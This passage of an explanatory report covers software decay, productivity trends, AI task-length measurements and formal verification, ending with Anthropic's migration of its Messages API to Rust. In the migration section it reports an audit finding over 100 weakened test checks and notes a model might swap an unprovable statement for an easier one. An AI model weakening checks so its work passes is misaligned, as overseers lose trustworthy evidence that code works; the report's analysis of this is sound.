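The company's records listed each edit's date, the file it affected and the number of lines added and deleted. They also grouped edits into modification requests, each covering all or part of the solution to a problem. Eick and colleagues analysed one subsystem of about 2,500 files, which had been through roughly 27,000 requests and 130,000 edits.

The share of requests that touched more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. This suggests that changes were spreading further through the code, though about 95% of requests still touched only one file. Eick and colleagues acknowledged that some of the increase could reflect the subsystem's growth. One group working on the switch had also switched from assigning developers particular modules to assigning them whole features, which may have contributed by leading them to combine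 edits to more files in a single request.

The boundaries between groups of modules also weakened. Eick and colleagues drew maps that placed modules close together if developers often changed them in the same request. In 1988 the maps showed two separate clusters, of 11 and 26 modules. The distance between the clusters, relative to their spread, fell from 6.4 in 1988 to 3.8 in 1989 and 3.6 in 1996. Most of the fall happened in the first year, while the share of requests touching several files rose mainly after 1990. But each map included all earlier changes, so later changes had less influence on it.

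The evidence links faults to recent changes rather than to age or size. The best model predicted a module's faults over two years by adding up its past changes, giving more weight to large and recent ones. A year-old change counted about 47% as much as a new one of the same size, and a two-year-old change 22% as much. Adding the module's size, its branch counts or the number of developers who had worked on it did not improve the predictions. In a second model, code had about two thirds as many faults as code a year younger.

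These results show that changes introduce faults, but they don't show that a change made in 1996 introduced more faults than a similar change made in 1989. Even in a program that never decayed, the modules that people had recently changed the most would probably have the most new faults.

The researchers had direct effort figures for only 54 features. Features that touched more files took more hours, but the model explained only 38% of the variation. In the model, features with more edits took less effort, apparently because about five features had taken a great deal of work but very few edits. Eick and colleagues called these results suggestive rather than definitive.

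### Twenty percent more effort each year

*Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases* (Graves and Mockus, 1998) gives a better estimate for the same switch. It covers 2,794 changes that 11 experienced developers completed in 45 months. Time sheets recorded each developer's monthly hours, but not how those hours were divided among changes. Graves and Mockus first split each developer's hours for a month equally among the changes that developer had open. They then estimated how effort depended on a change's size, purpose, date and developer, adjusted the split to match, and repeated the process until the estimates settled.

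The researchers found that a change took about 20% more effort than a similar one begun a year earlier. At that rate, the effort doubles in just under four years. The estimate ranges from 5% to 39%, which gives doubling times from about 14 years down to about two. Fixing a fault took about 1.8 times as much effort as adding new code in a change of the same size. As a check, the researchers asked seven of the developers to rate some of their own changes. The estimates identified the changes the developers had called hard, but did not distinguish easy changes from medium ones.

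This is some of the better evidence for the interaction explanation. All 11 developers had at least seven years' experience when the period began, so the rise is unlikely to come from training newcomers or from developers forgetting how the system worked. But the method attributes all their working hours to changes, and an earlier study found that developers there spent only 47% of their time coding changes. If the 11 spent more and more time in meetings or advising colleagues, their changes would have seemed to get harder. The features customers wanted may also have become harder to build.

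### The price of poor structure

Sturtevant's study of one firm's product also compared the output of each of 178 developers across releases, so differences in ability between people should not affect the result. A typical developer would produce 5,359 changed lines per release when working entirely in peripheral files and 3,594 when working entirely in the core of mutually dependent files. This drop of a third is smaller than the headline figure of 50%, but Sturtevant expected the full loss to be higher because core files also need more bug fixes, which take longer per line.

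Core files needed 3.4 times as many bug fixes as peripheral files with the same size, age, branch complexity and number of other changes. The result for staff turnover is much less certain, because only 17 of the 108 developers in that analysis left. The model estimated a 2% chance of leaving (range almost 0% to 14%) for a developer who worked only in peripheral files, and a 31% chance (range 15% to 51%) for one who worked only in core files. Sturtevant noted that the best developers might work in the core and also have the best offers from other firms.

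These comparisons only partly separate the effects of bad code from those of hard problems. The core may contain the product's most difficult functions, and a hard problem can take a week of thought but only ten lines of code. Sturtevant suggested following teams before and after a redesign, which would be a better test because the product's purpose would stay much the same.

Over the eight releases, the core grew from 35% of the files to 49%, but average output per developer did not steadily fall. It was 3,357 lines in the first release, 4,967 in the fifth and 3,676 in the last. The share of developers' work done in the core rose only from 61% to 72%, so Sturtevant's model would predict a fall in output of only about 4%. A realistic repair may have similarly modest benefits. Reducing the core's share of a developer's work from 70% to 50% would raise predicted output by about 8%. For a firm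 with 100 developers, that would add the equivalent of eight developer-years of work a year, so a redesign that took 16 developer-years would save as much time as it took within two years.

*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) compared 30,737 files from 39 commercial codebases. Its quality score comes from CodeScene, the company where Tornhill works, and is lower for code with problems such as duplication and units that do too many jobs. The times in the table are converted from minutes to days.

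| Quality of file | Files | Defects per file | Average time per issue | Average longest time for an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 27,352 | 0.25 | 5.4 days | 10 days |
| Warning | 3,035 | 0.94 | 9.7 days | 24 days |
| Alert | 350 | 3.70 | 12.2 days | 90 days |

The worst files had 15 times as many defects as the healthy ones, and issues in them took 124% longer to resolve. But Tornhill and Borg counted defects per file without adjusting for length. If the worst files were five times as long, they would have only three times as many defects per line. The times run from the start of work on an issue to the last related change, so they include any time spent waiting. The longest times are also hard to compare, because a file with more issues is more likely to have a very slow one.

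Tornhill and Borg acknowledged that frequent defects and rushed repairs could be making code worse, rather than the reverse. Their study does even less than Sturtevant's to separate the effects of bad code from those of hard problems, since it doesn't compare the same developer's work in different files. Even if poor quality caused the whole difference in defects, bringing every alert file up to the healthy standard would remove only about 11% of all defects, because so few files were in the alert category.

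### Is debt often a good bargain?

Sceptics can argue that programmers exaggerate the problem. Technical debt creates extra work only when someone changes the code, so Fowler advises leaving messy code alone if it is stable. A shortcut may never create extra work if the firm soon abandons the program. Capers Jones, a researcher quoted in *Laws of Programming revisited* (Braverman, 2014), estimates that about 35% of large systems are never finished. But he argues that poor quality is sometimes the reason for cancelling a project, and that measures of technical debt leave out that loss.

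The interest is also hard to measure, because nobody sees how long the same change would have taken in better code. Tornhill and Borg cite estimates that developers waste 23%, 36% or as much as 42% of their time on technical debt. At least the first two rely on developers' own reports. Tornhill and Borg also cite a study by Lenarduzzi and colleagues, which found no evidence that violating common coding rules affected how long issues took to resolve. That study included the time issues spent waiting in a queue, which could have hidden an effect on the time spent working on them.

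Fowler agrees that nobody can measure these effects objectively, but replies that teams usually underestimate how soon the debt will slow them down. He thinks neglecting quality starts to delay new features within weeks, so teams that take on debt to meet a deadline often deliver later than they would have without it. He gives no data for this, though it fits his example. With interest of two days per feature, a shortcut that saved three days has added four days of work by the end of the second feature, 12 working days later.

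The evidence from the switch supports a moderate version of each view. The code probably did become harder to change, but Eick and colleagues wrote that "evidence of dramatic, widespread decay is lacking", and developers could still add features after 15 years. The records also include restructuring and clean-up, so the 20% annual rise already reflects any repair the developers did. Eick and colleagues found only "suggestive" signs that this work slowed the decay, which would fit the exception for upkeep in Lehman's second law.

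How much a firm loses to decay depends on how much work it takes to prevent. Suppose a team makes 100 changes in its first year and does no repair, and the effort per change rises by 20% a year. It makes 83 changes in the second year, 69 in the third and 58 in the fourth. If spending 15% of its time on repair kept the effort per change constant, the team would make 85 changes every year, and by the end of the third year it would have made more changes in total than it would have without repair. If repair took 40% of its time, this would not happen until the eighth year. Neither study of the switch measured how much repair would have kept the effort constant.

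## Programmer productivity since the 1968 software crisis

The telephone switch was a single program, but people had asked since the 1960s whether programmers in general were keeping up with the systems they had to build. In October 1968 about 50 computing experts from 11 countries discussed the problem in Garmisch, Germany, at a conference sponsored by NATO's science committee. *Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) outlines the usual account, in which the experts had never met before, discovered that the same troubles affected many kinds of software, and agreed that there was a "software crisis".

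The people who spoke of a software crisis in 1968 were mostly thinking of very large systems. In the report of that year's conference, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), one participant estimated that OS/360 had taken at least 5,000 person-years of work. Another, Kenneth Kolence, disliked the word "crisis" and pointed out that sorting routines and payroll programs were not in crisis. J. W. Graham compared the industry's methods to building a whole aeroplane, pushing it off a cliff, letting it crash and starting again.

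Brian Randell, who co-edited the report, wrote in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* that the packaged software industry, which writes programs once and sells them to many customers, did not exist in 1968 and has since been very successful. But he added that some large systems written for a single customer still run into much the same trouble as they did then.

Whether productivity has improved depends on how it is measured. If 100 programmers spend a year writing an accounting program, users get far more from each hour of programming when 10,000 firms buy the program than when only one firm uses it, even though the programmers worked no faster. The output of an average programmer can also rise while the output of programmers on the very largest systems does not.

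### Brooks's prediction

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks predicted in 1986 that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. A tenfold gain in ten years is about 26% a year. Brooks returned to the prediction in 1995 in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*. According to the newsletter article *The mythical silver bullet*, he concluded that he had been right, and the prediction still holds today.

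Fred Brooks's "No Silver Bullet" (1986) correctly predicted that no single technique would raise programmer productivity tenfold within a decade, but the prediction was cautious. Two techniques that each raised productivity 3.2-fold would together have brought a tenfold gain without proving Brooks wrong. The prediction's success is therefore weak evidence that complexity was holding programmers back. The same prediction might be less safe today, now that AI models do some of the design work.

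### What counts as output

Measuring productivity in lines of code favors longer programs. Suppose a programmer takes 100 hours to write a feature in 1,000 lines, then switches to a more concise language and writes a similar feature in 50 hours and 300 lines. The work takes half as long, but measured productivity falls from ten lines an hour to six.

Function points avoid this problem by measuring what a program does for its users. An analyst counts features such as inputs, outputs and stored files, and gives more weight to the complicated ones. The result depends on the counting rules. One revision in Finland replaced a three-point complexity scale with a five-point scale and stopped treating a whole database as a single file. Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, call function points "the least bad alternative".

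Both measures leave out work that other people and machines have done. A programmer who needs to encrypt messages can call a library in a few lines instead of writing thousands. Faster computers also save programmers from spending weeks making a program small and quick enough to run. These savings can hide the extra effort that growing complexity requires. If better tools and hardware cut the effort per function by 8% a year while growing complexity adds 5%, the effort still falls by about 3% a year, and measured productivity improves.

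### The long-run records

Premraj and colleagues analysed 602 projects that 32 Finnish companies carried out between 1978 and 2003. Most were new programs for businesses such as banks and insurers. *Benchmarking Software Development Productivity*, an earlier study by Maxwell and Forselius, covered 206 projects from 26 companies in the same collection. These older projects, which started between 1978 and 1994, produced an average of 0.177 function points an hour. Projects that started from 1997 onwards averaged 0.233, about a third more. If the typical projects in the two groups were ten years apart, productivity grew by about 3% a year.

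The gains varied greatly between industries.

| Industry | Function points per 100 hours, 1978–94 | Function points per 100 hours, 1997–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 34 | 34 | about 0% |
| Retail | 25 | 28 | +10% |
| Public administration | 23 | 27 | +16% |
| Insurance | 12 | 19 | +65% |
| Banking | 12 | 24 | +104% |

The organisation that collected the data suggested that banks were benefiting from their investment in three-level architectures, which typically separate the user interface, the business rules and the stored data. If so, better module boundaries helped double the banks' productivity, though Premraj and colleagues did not test this.

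Productivity improved until the early 1990s, slipped until about 1997, then improved more slowly and levelled off. The early part of this trend is uncertain because there is little data from before the late 1980s. Banks and insurers, the least productive groups, made up a growing share of the projects, so the later slowdown would have looked worse without the adjustment for industry. The year a project started explained only 8% of the variation in productivity, while the company that ran it explained 26%.

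Larger projects in the Finnish data did not take noticeably more effort per function point. Effort grew as size to the power 0.96, with a confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.01, whereas COCOMO's exponents are all above 1. Among maintenance projects the exponent was only 0.73, so a project ten times as large took about 5.4 times the effort. Errors in measuring size may have lowered these exponents, as Jørgensen and Kitchenham's work on such formulas implies. The largest project had 5,060 function points, or roughly half a million lines of COBOL by a common rule of thumb. That is small compared with the telephone switch, so the data can't show whether costs rise more steeply in very large systems.

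TechWell's *Long-Term Trends* (2015), however, reports that productivity fell in QSM's project records, along with project size and effort. It also reports that the average project took about two years in the early 1980s and ten to eleven months from 1995 onwards. QSM suggests that productivity fell because projects have been getting smaller, and larger projects have higher measured productivity.

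A shift toward smaller projects can lower average productivity even when both large and small projects improve. Suppose large projects produce 20 function points per person-month and small ones produce 10. If nine in ten projects are large, the average is 19. If both kinds then improve by a fifth but only one project in ten is large, the average falls to 13.2. But Finnish projects also seem to have become smaller over time, and their measured productivity rose, so project size may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

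Official statistics are little help in measuring how programmer productivity has changed. In the United States, statisticians have estimated the price of software that firms write for their own use largely from the cost of programmers, which more or less assumes that productivity stays the same.

None of these records tracks a single program as it grows, which would be the best test of a complexity brake. Average productivity can rise across an industry while each program becomes harder to change, because new projects start with little old code. *Are We More Productive Now?* tracked two commercial programs for 18 months, using records of changes and estimates of the effort standard tasks would take. Productivity rose in one and fell in the other.

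### Slow gains from compiler research

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, are a common example of diminishing returns in software. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Todd Proebsting roughly estimated how much compiler research had sped up programs. He assumed that compiler optimisation made a typical program run about four times as fast, and that researchers had worked on optimisation for 36 years. On those assumptions, research had doubled program speed every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. Hardware speed was then doubling about every 18 months.

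In 2001 Kevin Scott checked the factor of four and found about three for programs that mostly handle whole numbers and about eight for heavy numerical work. Over 36 years, these factors would mean doubling every 23 and 12 years respectively.

Compiler complexity may not be the cause of such slow gains. Researchers probably found the most valuable optimisations first, and no compiler can remove work that a program has to do. Proebsting's estimate is an average over the whole period, so it does not show that progress slowed. It also leaves out what may be the main benefit of compilers, which is that they let programmers use languages that would otherwise run too slowly to be useful.

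### Experienced developers with AI tools

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, which averaged over a million lines of code. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had sped them up.

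METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

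Leaving out even one such task can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 110 hours to 83, or by 25%. If the developer holds back the last task, the measured saving is only 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high values.

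The follow-up trial does not support the conclusion some people drew from the original, that AI tools were of little use in large, old programs. The returning developers, who had come from large and mature projects, saved more time than the new developers, whose projects included smaller and younger programs. However, the two confidence intervals overlap a great deal, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Neither trial compared the same developer's work in small and large programs.

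### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR also measures what AI models can do by themselves. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. METR had few long tasks, so in January 2026 it raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of a total of 228 tasks.

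*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

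The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the differences between people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

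Models do worse on some kinds of real work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a time horizon of a few hours at most, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. That software may be tightly coupled, since its speed depends on many parts at once, but the tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

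The gap looks much wider at a success rate of 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with a projection of METR's trend that gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Critics have objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make a high success rate hard to reach on tasks of any length.

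AI models are also weaker at tasks with no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The newest models had nevertheless improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Decisions about how to divide a program into modules are similarly hard to check, because the results of a bad choice may take years to appear.

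A time horizon is also a poor guide to how large a program a model can handle. A 27-hour task might involve writing a small program from scratch or finding the three lines that need changing in a very large one. Still, the trend can be roughly compared with the rate at which code decays. At the telephone switch, a similar change took about 20% more effort each year, so a ten-hour change would take 12 hours a year later. If a model's horizon grew from 10 hours to 100 in the same year, that growth would easily outpace the decay, provided the trend carried over to work in old code.

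How much a model's ability to do longer tasks raises productivity also depends on how often it succeeds and how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a programmer 27 hours, and a model succeeds at it half the time. If checking the model's work takes five hours and the programmer does the failed tasks by hand, the average task takes 5 + 27/2, or 18.5 hours, about 1.5 times as fast as without the model. With a 90% success rate, it takes 7.7 hours, or 3.5 times as fast. Checking limits the gain, as with the Linux patches, so even a model that always succeeded would make the work only 5.4 times as fast.

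OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) acknowledges a similar limit. The company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other bottlenecks. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, still lists lines of code changed among the measures of output. An agent can produce lines at almost no cost, so line counts are an even worse guide to its productivity than to a person's.

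## Testing and verification: the seL4 kernel and Anthropic's Messages API

Someone has to check whether code works, however quickly a programmer or a model writes it. As a program grows, testing can become a larger job than writing the code. The hundredth feature may take no more effort to write than the tenth, but a tester has to consider how it behaves alongside 99 others instead of nine.

### Testing combinations

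A program that stores *n* bits of data has up to 2ⁿ possible states. If it stores only 64 bits, or eight bytes, checking every state at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Many of these states never occur in practice, but most programs store far more than eight bytes, so testers can try only a tiny sample.

There are fewer combinations of features, but their number also grows faster than the program. A program with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples of features that might interfere with one another. A tester who spent a minute on each would need about two working weeks for the pairs and more than a year for the triples. One more feature would add 100 pairs and 4,950 triples.

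In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failures in several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser, and found that nearly all involved only a few interacting conditions. If so, testers only have to try every combination of a few conditions rather than every state, and each test covers many of these combinations.

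For example, each test of the 100-feature program could turn every feature on or off at random. Any three features have eight possible settings, so one test has a 7/8 chance of missing a particular setting. After *N* tests, the average number of settings still untried is 161,700 × 8 × (7/8)^*N*, which drops below one at 106 tests.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | All on-off combinations | Random tests until fewer than one setting of three features is untried, on average |
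|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 | 52 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ | 106 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | about 10³⁰¹ | 158 |

Testing for faults that depend on three conditions or fewer requires only about 50% more tests when a program grows from 100 features to 1,000. The number of tests needed therefore grows much more slowly than the program.

Testing is often harder than this calculation implies, partly because the calculation ignores timing. Ten requests that arrive together can finish in about 3.6 million orders. Rare combinations also matter more in heavily used programs. If all settings are equally common, a fault that occurs only when 20 features have particular settings will affect about one request in a million. Few people would report such a fault in a medical device, but it would occur about a thousand times a day in a service that handles a billion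 requests daily. Someone also has to know the correct result of each test, and for some programs nobody has written that down.

### Proofs that cover every state

Formal verification produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The proof can cover every state of the program without testing any of them.

In the shop's order system, a price of up to a million pence and a whole-number discount from 0 to 100% allow about 101 million inputs. To be sure that a discounted price is never negative and never higher than the original, the programmer only needs to notice that the program multiplies the price by a number between 0 and 1. That argument covers every input, and it would be no longer if prices could go up to a billion pence.

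Proofs can also be modular. A proof about the billing module can use the guarantee that discounted prices stay within this range, without mentioning how the pricing module calculates them. If modules rely on one another only through guarantees like this, proving things about a new module doesn't have to take more work as the program grows.

The work of proving a program correct grows faster when many parts of the program can change the same data. The proof then needs invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever the program does, such as "no item has a negative price". Every operation must preserve every invariant, so a program with 50 operations and 10 invariants needs 500 small proofs. If both numbers double, it needs 2,000. Tight coupling can therefore slow down proofs much as it slows down changes.

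### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a microkernel, which does only the most basic jobs of a kernel and leaves others, such as running device drivers, to separate programs. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, making it nearly 5,000 times smaller than Linux. Researchers in Sydney completed the proof in 2009. It was apparently the first proof of full functional correctness for a general-purpose operating-system kernel, which means that the C code always behaves as its specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

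The researchers assumed that the hardware, assembly code and compiler worked correctly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, they also left out 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel, so the proof covered 7,500 lines. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 for every line of verified code. It would have filled about 3,500 printed pages, and no one on the team could keep all of it in their head.

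The whole project took about 25 person-years. About 12 went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. COCOMO's formula for embedded software predicts that writing a program of this size would take about four person-years, so proving the kernel correct took roughly three times the predicted effort of writing it.

That ratio may not apply to other programs. Reducing a kernel to the bare minimum leaves parts that depend heavily on one another, so even a small change to seL4 can require extensive repairs to its proof. In one late change, the team added a single-use permission to reply to a message. This affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants about permissions in general, and repairing the proof took about 17% of the original proof effort.

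In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues compared the size of statements with the length of their proofs in seL4 and two other large verification projects. A statement's size depends on how many definitions are needed to express it. Proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long.

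If the effort of writing a proof is proportional to its length, someone who works ten times as fast can prove a statement only about 3.2 times as large in the same time. This is the same relationship as in the tightly coupled shop. But proof length grows with the square of each statement's size, so proving several small statements takes less proof than proving one large one. Ten statements of size 10 need 1,000 units of proof (10 × 10²), while one statement of size 100 needs 10,000. Whether a larger program needs larger statements, or only more of them, depends on how well its designers have separated its parts.

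This is better evidence for the interaction explanation than most of the historical cases, because the researchers measured the length of the finished proofs instead of working hours, and meetings and staff turnover don't make a proof longer. But people wrote these proofs and may have missed shorter ones for the statements they found hardest to understand.

A proof can also make up for programmers' limited memory. After a change to the code, the proof checker finds every proof step that no longer works, so programmers don't need to remember which parts relied on the old behaviour. This may help explain how the team could keep extending its work. Klein, Andronick and colleagues' *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes later proofs that the compiled kernel matches the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler, and that the kernel enforces its access rules.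 Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* adds that the proofs now cover several hardware platforms and many new features.

### Proofs written by AI

Twelve person-years for 7,500 lines is far too expensive for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this. He argued that proofs suit AI models because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so they can trust the proof without reading it.

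Models could already do some of this work in 2025. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues collected 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in Rust and tested four models on them. The best combination of model and tools completed over 80% of the tasks. However, people had already organised the proofs into pieces, so the models didn't have to decide how to divide them.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a much larger proof. In 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, worked largely by itself for 11 days and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had started their own project in 2024 and expected it to take years.

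The Fermat proof has 65 times as many lines as the original seL4 proof. At the seL4 team's average pace, writing that many lines would have taken nearly 800 person-years. The comparison is very rough, because the two proofs use different languages and Claude may have needed more lines than a person would. Still, a proof's length and number of parts are no longer much of an obstacle in mathematics, at least when people have already worked out the argument.

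Mathematics is also an easier case than most software, partly because the statement to be proved can be short and stable. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and its meaning hasn't changed since the 1600s. It resembles what Lehman called an S-type program, which only has to meet a fixed specification. A payroll program's specification is long and changes whenever the tax rules do.

AI models have begun to prove properties of ordinary software too. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

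The researchers started from existing fuzzing tests, which feed a program many random or unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They automatically turned each test into a specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. An input of that size has over 500 million bits, so there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, and fuzzing can try only a negligible fraction of them.

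Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them, as the Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, so these proofs are probably longer relative to the code than seL4's, although they establish much less. A compression library that always returned an empty file would never crash, so proving that a library never crashes doesn't show that it compresses files correctly. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

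Proving that a program won't crash therefore takes far less effort than it used to. There is less evidence about proving full correctness for large programs whose parts affect one another, and the seL4 results suggest that the effort would rise fastest for those programs.

### What a proof depends on

A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input. Writing a complete specification is easy enough for sorting, but much harder for a program that detects fraud or lays out a web page.

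Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this has become the main difficulty as proofs get easier to produce. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in presenting it as skilled work, but their example supports them. An Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have Claude describe a piece of software in formal languages, and got 16 sets of proposed repairs. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method good, but point out that it doesn't establish whether the software is correct, because the model chose what to describe and what to assume. If the model gets a program's purpose wrong, it can prove that the program meets the wrong specification.

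The software around a proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the code that every program written in Lean needs in order to run, and the proof relied on that code being correct.

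For similar reasons, the seL4 project still runs tests, partly to check code that its proof assumes to be correct. But the project's website describes strong evidence that proofs work. Researchers used a tool called Csmith to look for errors in compilers, including CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. In the stages of compilation that the proof covers, they spent about six years of processor time and found none of the bugs that turned up in every other compiler they tested.

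Writing a good specification, like designing the program, requires knowing what users want. People often learn this only after using the program, as Cunningham's team did with WyCash, and a faster prover doesn't help them learn it sooner.

### Moving the Messages API to Rust

Many programs have no full specification, and their users depend on details that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's Messages API, which customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps use to send requests to Claude, is one such program. *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company moved it from the programming language Python to Rust, which needs less processor time for each request. Traffic had grown about 1,800-fold since early 2024. The account is Anthropic's own, and the company sells the model that did much of the migration.

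Claude wrote a first version of the core request path in about a week. In April 2026 that version passed about 98% of the tests. But when engineers compared it with the existing service on inputs from real use, only about a quarter of the results matched.

Both figures could be accurate. If handling a request involved 69 steps, and each had an independent 98% chance of matching the old service, all of them would match for only 0.98⁶⁹, or about 25%, of requests. A few common differences, such as an extra field in every reply, could also have spoiled most of the results. That problem would be much quicker to fix. In either case, customers used the service in ways that programmers hadn't thought to test.

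The tests had also become less strict. An audit found more than 100 weakened checks. For example, a check that requires a bill of exactly £12.50 is weakened if it is changed to accept any bill. If whoever writes the code can also change the tests, a high pass rate is weak evidence that the code works. Proofs carry the same risk, because a model that can't prove a statement may be able to replace it with an easier one.

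Anthropic therefore used the running Python service as its standard of correctness. Engineers gave the old and new versions the same inputs and compared the results, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. Customers normally keep getting the old version's answers during such a comparison, so mistakes in the new version don't harm them. An agent can't make the new version pass by weakening a check unless it can change the old service or the comparison program. The comparison continued until September.

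TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the finished version uses about 70% less processor time per request, so the same computers can handle about 3.3 times as many requests. It also says that getting the code ready took months of testing and human review. The first version took a week to write, and writing it instantly would have shortened the project by less than 5%. The remaining time included repairs to the code by the agents as well as checking.

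Anthropic describes this as the reverse of the usual situation, where a solution is harder to find than to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and a proof is similarly harder to find than to check. Some earlier rewrites also had reliable checks. According to Willison (2026), for instance, the test suite for the JavaScript tool Bun contained a million assertions that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The Messages API had nothing as complete, so its customers' requests had to serve as the tests.

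How long this takes depends partly on how often unusual requests arrive. If a quirk affects one request in ten million, engineers need to compare about 30 million requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A busy service may receive that many quickly. But if some requests arrive only at the end of each month, engineers may have to wait a month to see them, however fast their agents work. They could write such requests themselves only if they already knew what to include.

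A better model might have needed less checking. The old service's quirks were all in its Python code or in software it relied on, so a model that read this code more carefully could have reproduced more of them on the first attempt. Anthropic would still have needed a way to check that it had done so. The code also doesn't show which quirks customers depend on, so the safest course was to reproduce nearly all of them, including any that were mistakes.

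Comparing two versions works only when an old version exists and the new one is meant to behave the same way. If Anthropic adds a feature to the API, there is no earlier behavior to compare it with, so someone has to decide what the feature should do.

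## Rewriting from scratch: Netscape and Bun

Anthropic replaced the old code of its Messages API outright, which programmers have long warned against. When a program becomes hard to change, its owners can instead restructure it gradually or replace it piece by piece while the rest keeps running. The best-known argument against starting again concerns Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web.

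### Spolsky's case against rewriting

In *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*, published on Joel on Software in April 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its browser "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". Netscape had released version 4.0 in June 1997 and never released a version 5. Version 6.0 was just reaching its first public test when Spolsky wrote.

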